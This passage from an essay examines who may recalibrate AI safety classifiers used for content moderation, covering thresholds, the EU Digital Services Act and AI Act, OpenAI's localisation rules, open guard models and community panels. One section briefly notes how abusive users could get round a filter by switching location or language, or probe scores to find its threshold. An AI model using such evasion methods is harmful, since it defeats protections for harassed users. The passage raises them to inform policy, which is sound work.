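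A plan for thresholds would look different, because no test can show that a new trade-off is right, but it could still set limits. Before October 2023, for instance, Meta could have written down who may lower a threshold in a crisis, how far, for how long, and what evidence would justify treating one population differently. Meta would then have had to debate those rules before it knew whom they would affect. A new harm definition is more like a new intended use, which a regulator following FDA's approach would want to review separately.

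A plan approved in advance may not cover what happens. A war can bring new slogans within days, and a company that has to wait for a regulator may leave real threats online. An emergency exception would help if it expired automatically, so that the company had to make its case again to keep the change. No regulator currently approves such plans for ordinary safety classifiers.

### What European law requires

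Two European Union laws come closer to addressing safety classifiers. The Digital Services Act covers online services that carry other people's content, and its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation for each official EU language.

This would have exposed a problem like the one with Perspective API's German scores, if a large platform had relied on them. But it would not help someone in Berlin who writes in Arabic or Turkish, since neither is one of the EU's 24 official languages. The figures for German also might not reveal a problem with one dialect. A single accuracy figure combines false positives with false negatives, so it could stay the same while a platform hid many more harmless posts and missed fewer harmful ones.

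Under the Act, a platform must tell users about any significant change to its terms and conditions, which would include many changes to a harm definition. It can usually change a threshold without telling them, even if this has a larger effect on what they can post. The largest platforms must also assess how their moderation systems affect risks such as harm to free expression, taking regional and linguistic differences into account, but they don't need permission before they recalibrate.

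These reporting rules apply to content that users provide, so they cover a classifier that moderates social network comments but not one that checks a chatbot's own answers.

The EU's AI Act has rules that seem well suited to recalibration, but they mostly don't apply to safety classifiers. Developers of "high-risk" systems must use data that reflect the geographical setting where people will use them. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", and whoever made the change can take on the developer's legal duties. Changes the developer planned for in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, which resembles FDA's approach.

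The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, policing and deciding who gets public benefits, but not ordinary content moderation. These requirements would therefore apply to a model that ranks job applicants but not to one that blocks insults in a comment section. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for the uses on this list.

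### What AI companies let others change

Few laws limit how AI companies make local versions of their products, so the companies mostly write their own rules. When OpenAI began offering to adapt its products for individual countries, Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) identified one of the big questions as how far the company would customise ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) gives part of an answer. Local versions may use local languages and accents, follow local laws and reflect cultural norms. A pilot for students in Estonia, for example, uses the local curriculum. In ChatGPT itself, localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in that answer what type of information is missing and why.

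OpenAI also sets some limits that apply everywhere its models are used, whatever a government wants. It says it won't allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or to be used to exclude or manipulate people on a large scale.

OpenAI's policy is fairly clear about what a model may say, and its promise to mark legal omissions is stronger than anything Meta offered Palestinian users whose comments it hid. But the policy doesn't mention safety classifiers or their thresholds, so it doesn't show who could make a filter stricter for one country or whether users there would find out. The promise covers omissions that the law requires. If OpenAI chose to lower a threshold and its filter became more cautious about protests, users who asked about one might not be told.

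Businesses that build on OpenAI's models have more control over their own filters, because they choose their own thresholds for its moderation scores.

Open guard models give the deploying organisation almost complete control. ROOST is a foundation that works with OpenAI and others on open safety models. In a transcript published by SayIt, a ROOST co-founder says the policy an organisation gives such a model can cover local laws, the organisation's own rules, and social and cultural norms. An organisation that runs the model on its own computers can rewrite the policy overnight, possibly without the developer ever knowing.

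With an open model from OpenAI, a Taiwanese forum can write its own rules on political speech, but this doesn't give its users any more say in them. A government could use the same model to block criticism of its leaders, and OpenAI could do little to enforce its limits once the model was running on the government's machines. Any effective requirement to test or disclose a recalibration of an open model therefore has to apply to the organisation that uses the classifier, since the developer can't enforce one.

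### Should the people affected have a say?

There are two reasons to involve the people a classifier affects. Speakers of a dialect can recognise misreadings that the developer's staff would miss, so their help makes the scores more accurate. They also live with the errors, which gives them a claim to help decide how to trade off false positives against false negatives, even if they know nothing about statistics.

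The second reason applies to people the filter protects from threats and insults as well as to those who complain about wrongful blocks. A panel of only users whose posts the system had removed would probably choose too high a threshold, and a panel of only people who had been harassed might choose one that is too low.

Canada's experience shows how slow community participation can be. Under an agreement between the prison service and the University of Regina, an Indigenous-led research team described what would be needed to develop a risk assessment tool for Indigenous people. The ombudsman found no definite plan to act on the team's work. The prison service said that changes in the research team and difficulties in working with communities had caused delays. The ombudsman accepted that building a tool with communities takes a lot of money and time, but did not accept this as an excuse for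 further delay.

Asking people to help with a recalibration should take far less effort than building a new tool with them. If three local speakers each label 1,000 posts at a minute per post, the work takes 50 hours. Meta could easily do that for every dialect it moderates. A small forum with users in ten languages would need 500 hours and might not manage it, so it would make sense to expect more from large companies, or to let small ones share labelled samples.

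Delay may be a worse problem than expense. The prison service kept using the old tests while it reviewed and consulted, and for years the unfinished review helped it in court. An operator could also answer every complaint by announcing another consultation. It would have less reason to do so if a temporary safeguard, such as human review of blocked posts, applied from the start of the consultation until the operator made a decision.

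A majority vote can make things worse for people a classifier already works badly for. Suppose 90% of a country's users speak the main language and 10% speak a minority dialect that the classifier often misclassifies. A strict threshold protects everyone from abuse, but most of the wrongful blocks fall on the minority. The majority could vote for that threshold in good faith without noticing those blocks. The same could happen within the minority if its most respected members considered posts by its gay or non-religious members offensive.

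Showing voters the error rates for each group would help with honest mistakes, but not with hostility. Protecting a group from hostile voters requires putting some questions outside the panel's power. OpenAI's ban on enabling persecution is one such limit, though a company can change its policy more easily than a country can change its constitution. Courts are better placed to protect a small group, as Ewert's case shows, but his case took 18 years.

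It also matters who chooses the participants and what power they have. The Canadian prison service is setting up a research circle of Indigenous elders, scholars and community leaders. Its role is to "guide and advise", so the service can reject its advice. The circle could still improve the research, but it doesn't give Indigenous people authority over the tests. For that, a panel would need at least the power to delay a change, or to make the operator publish its reasons for rejecting the panel's advice.

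Operators often object that people who know how a filter works will find ways around it. The National Research Council's committee similarly worried that job applicants might claim to belong to a minority when they took the test and not mention it at work. If a platform had a more lenient threshold for one country or language, abusive users elsewhere could change their location settings or add a few words in that language.

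That is a good reason to be careful with separate thresholds, but a weaker one for keeping all thresholds secret. Knowing that a system blocks at 0.80 is of little use without access to message scores, and anyone who can see the scores or send many test messages will find the threshold anyway. The risk is greatest when a company publishes both an exact threshold and a free tool that scores any text.

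The operator could ask a panel how many missed insults would be as bad as one harmless comment wrongly hidden, so the panel doesn't need to discuss thresholds. If the panel answers three, the cost formula gives a threshold of 0.75 on well-calibrated scores. Statisticians would then check the calibration, and the panel could look at a sample of the comments that the new threshold would hide and release, in case it wanted to change its answer.

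The operator could publish that answer, along with the error rates for each population and the date of every change. If it had good evidence that people were exploiting the exact threshold, it could show the threshold only to an independent auditor until it changed again, and then publish the old one.
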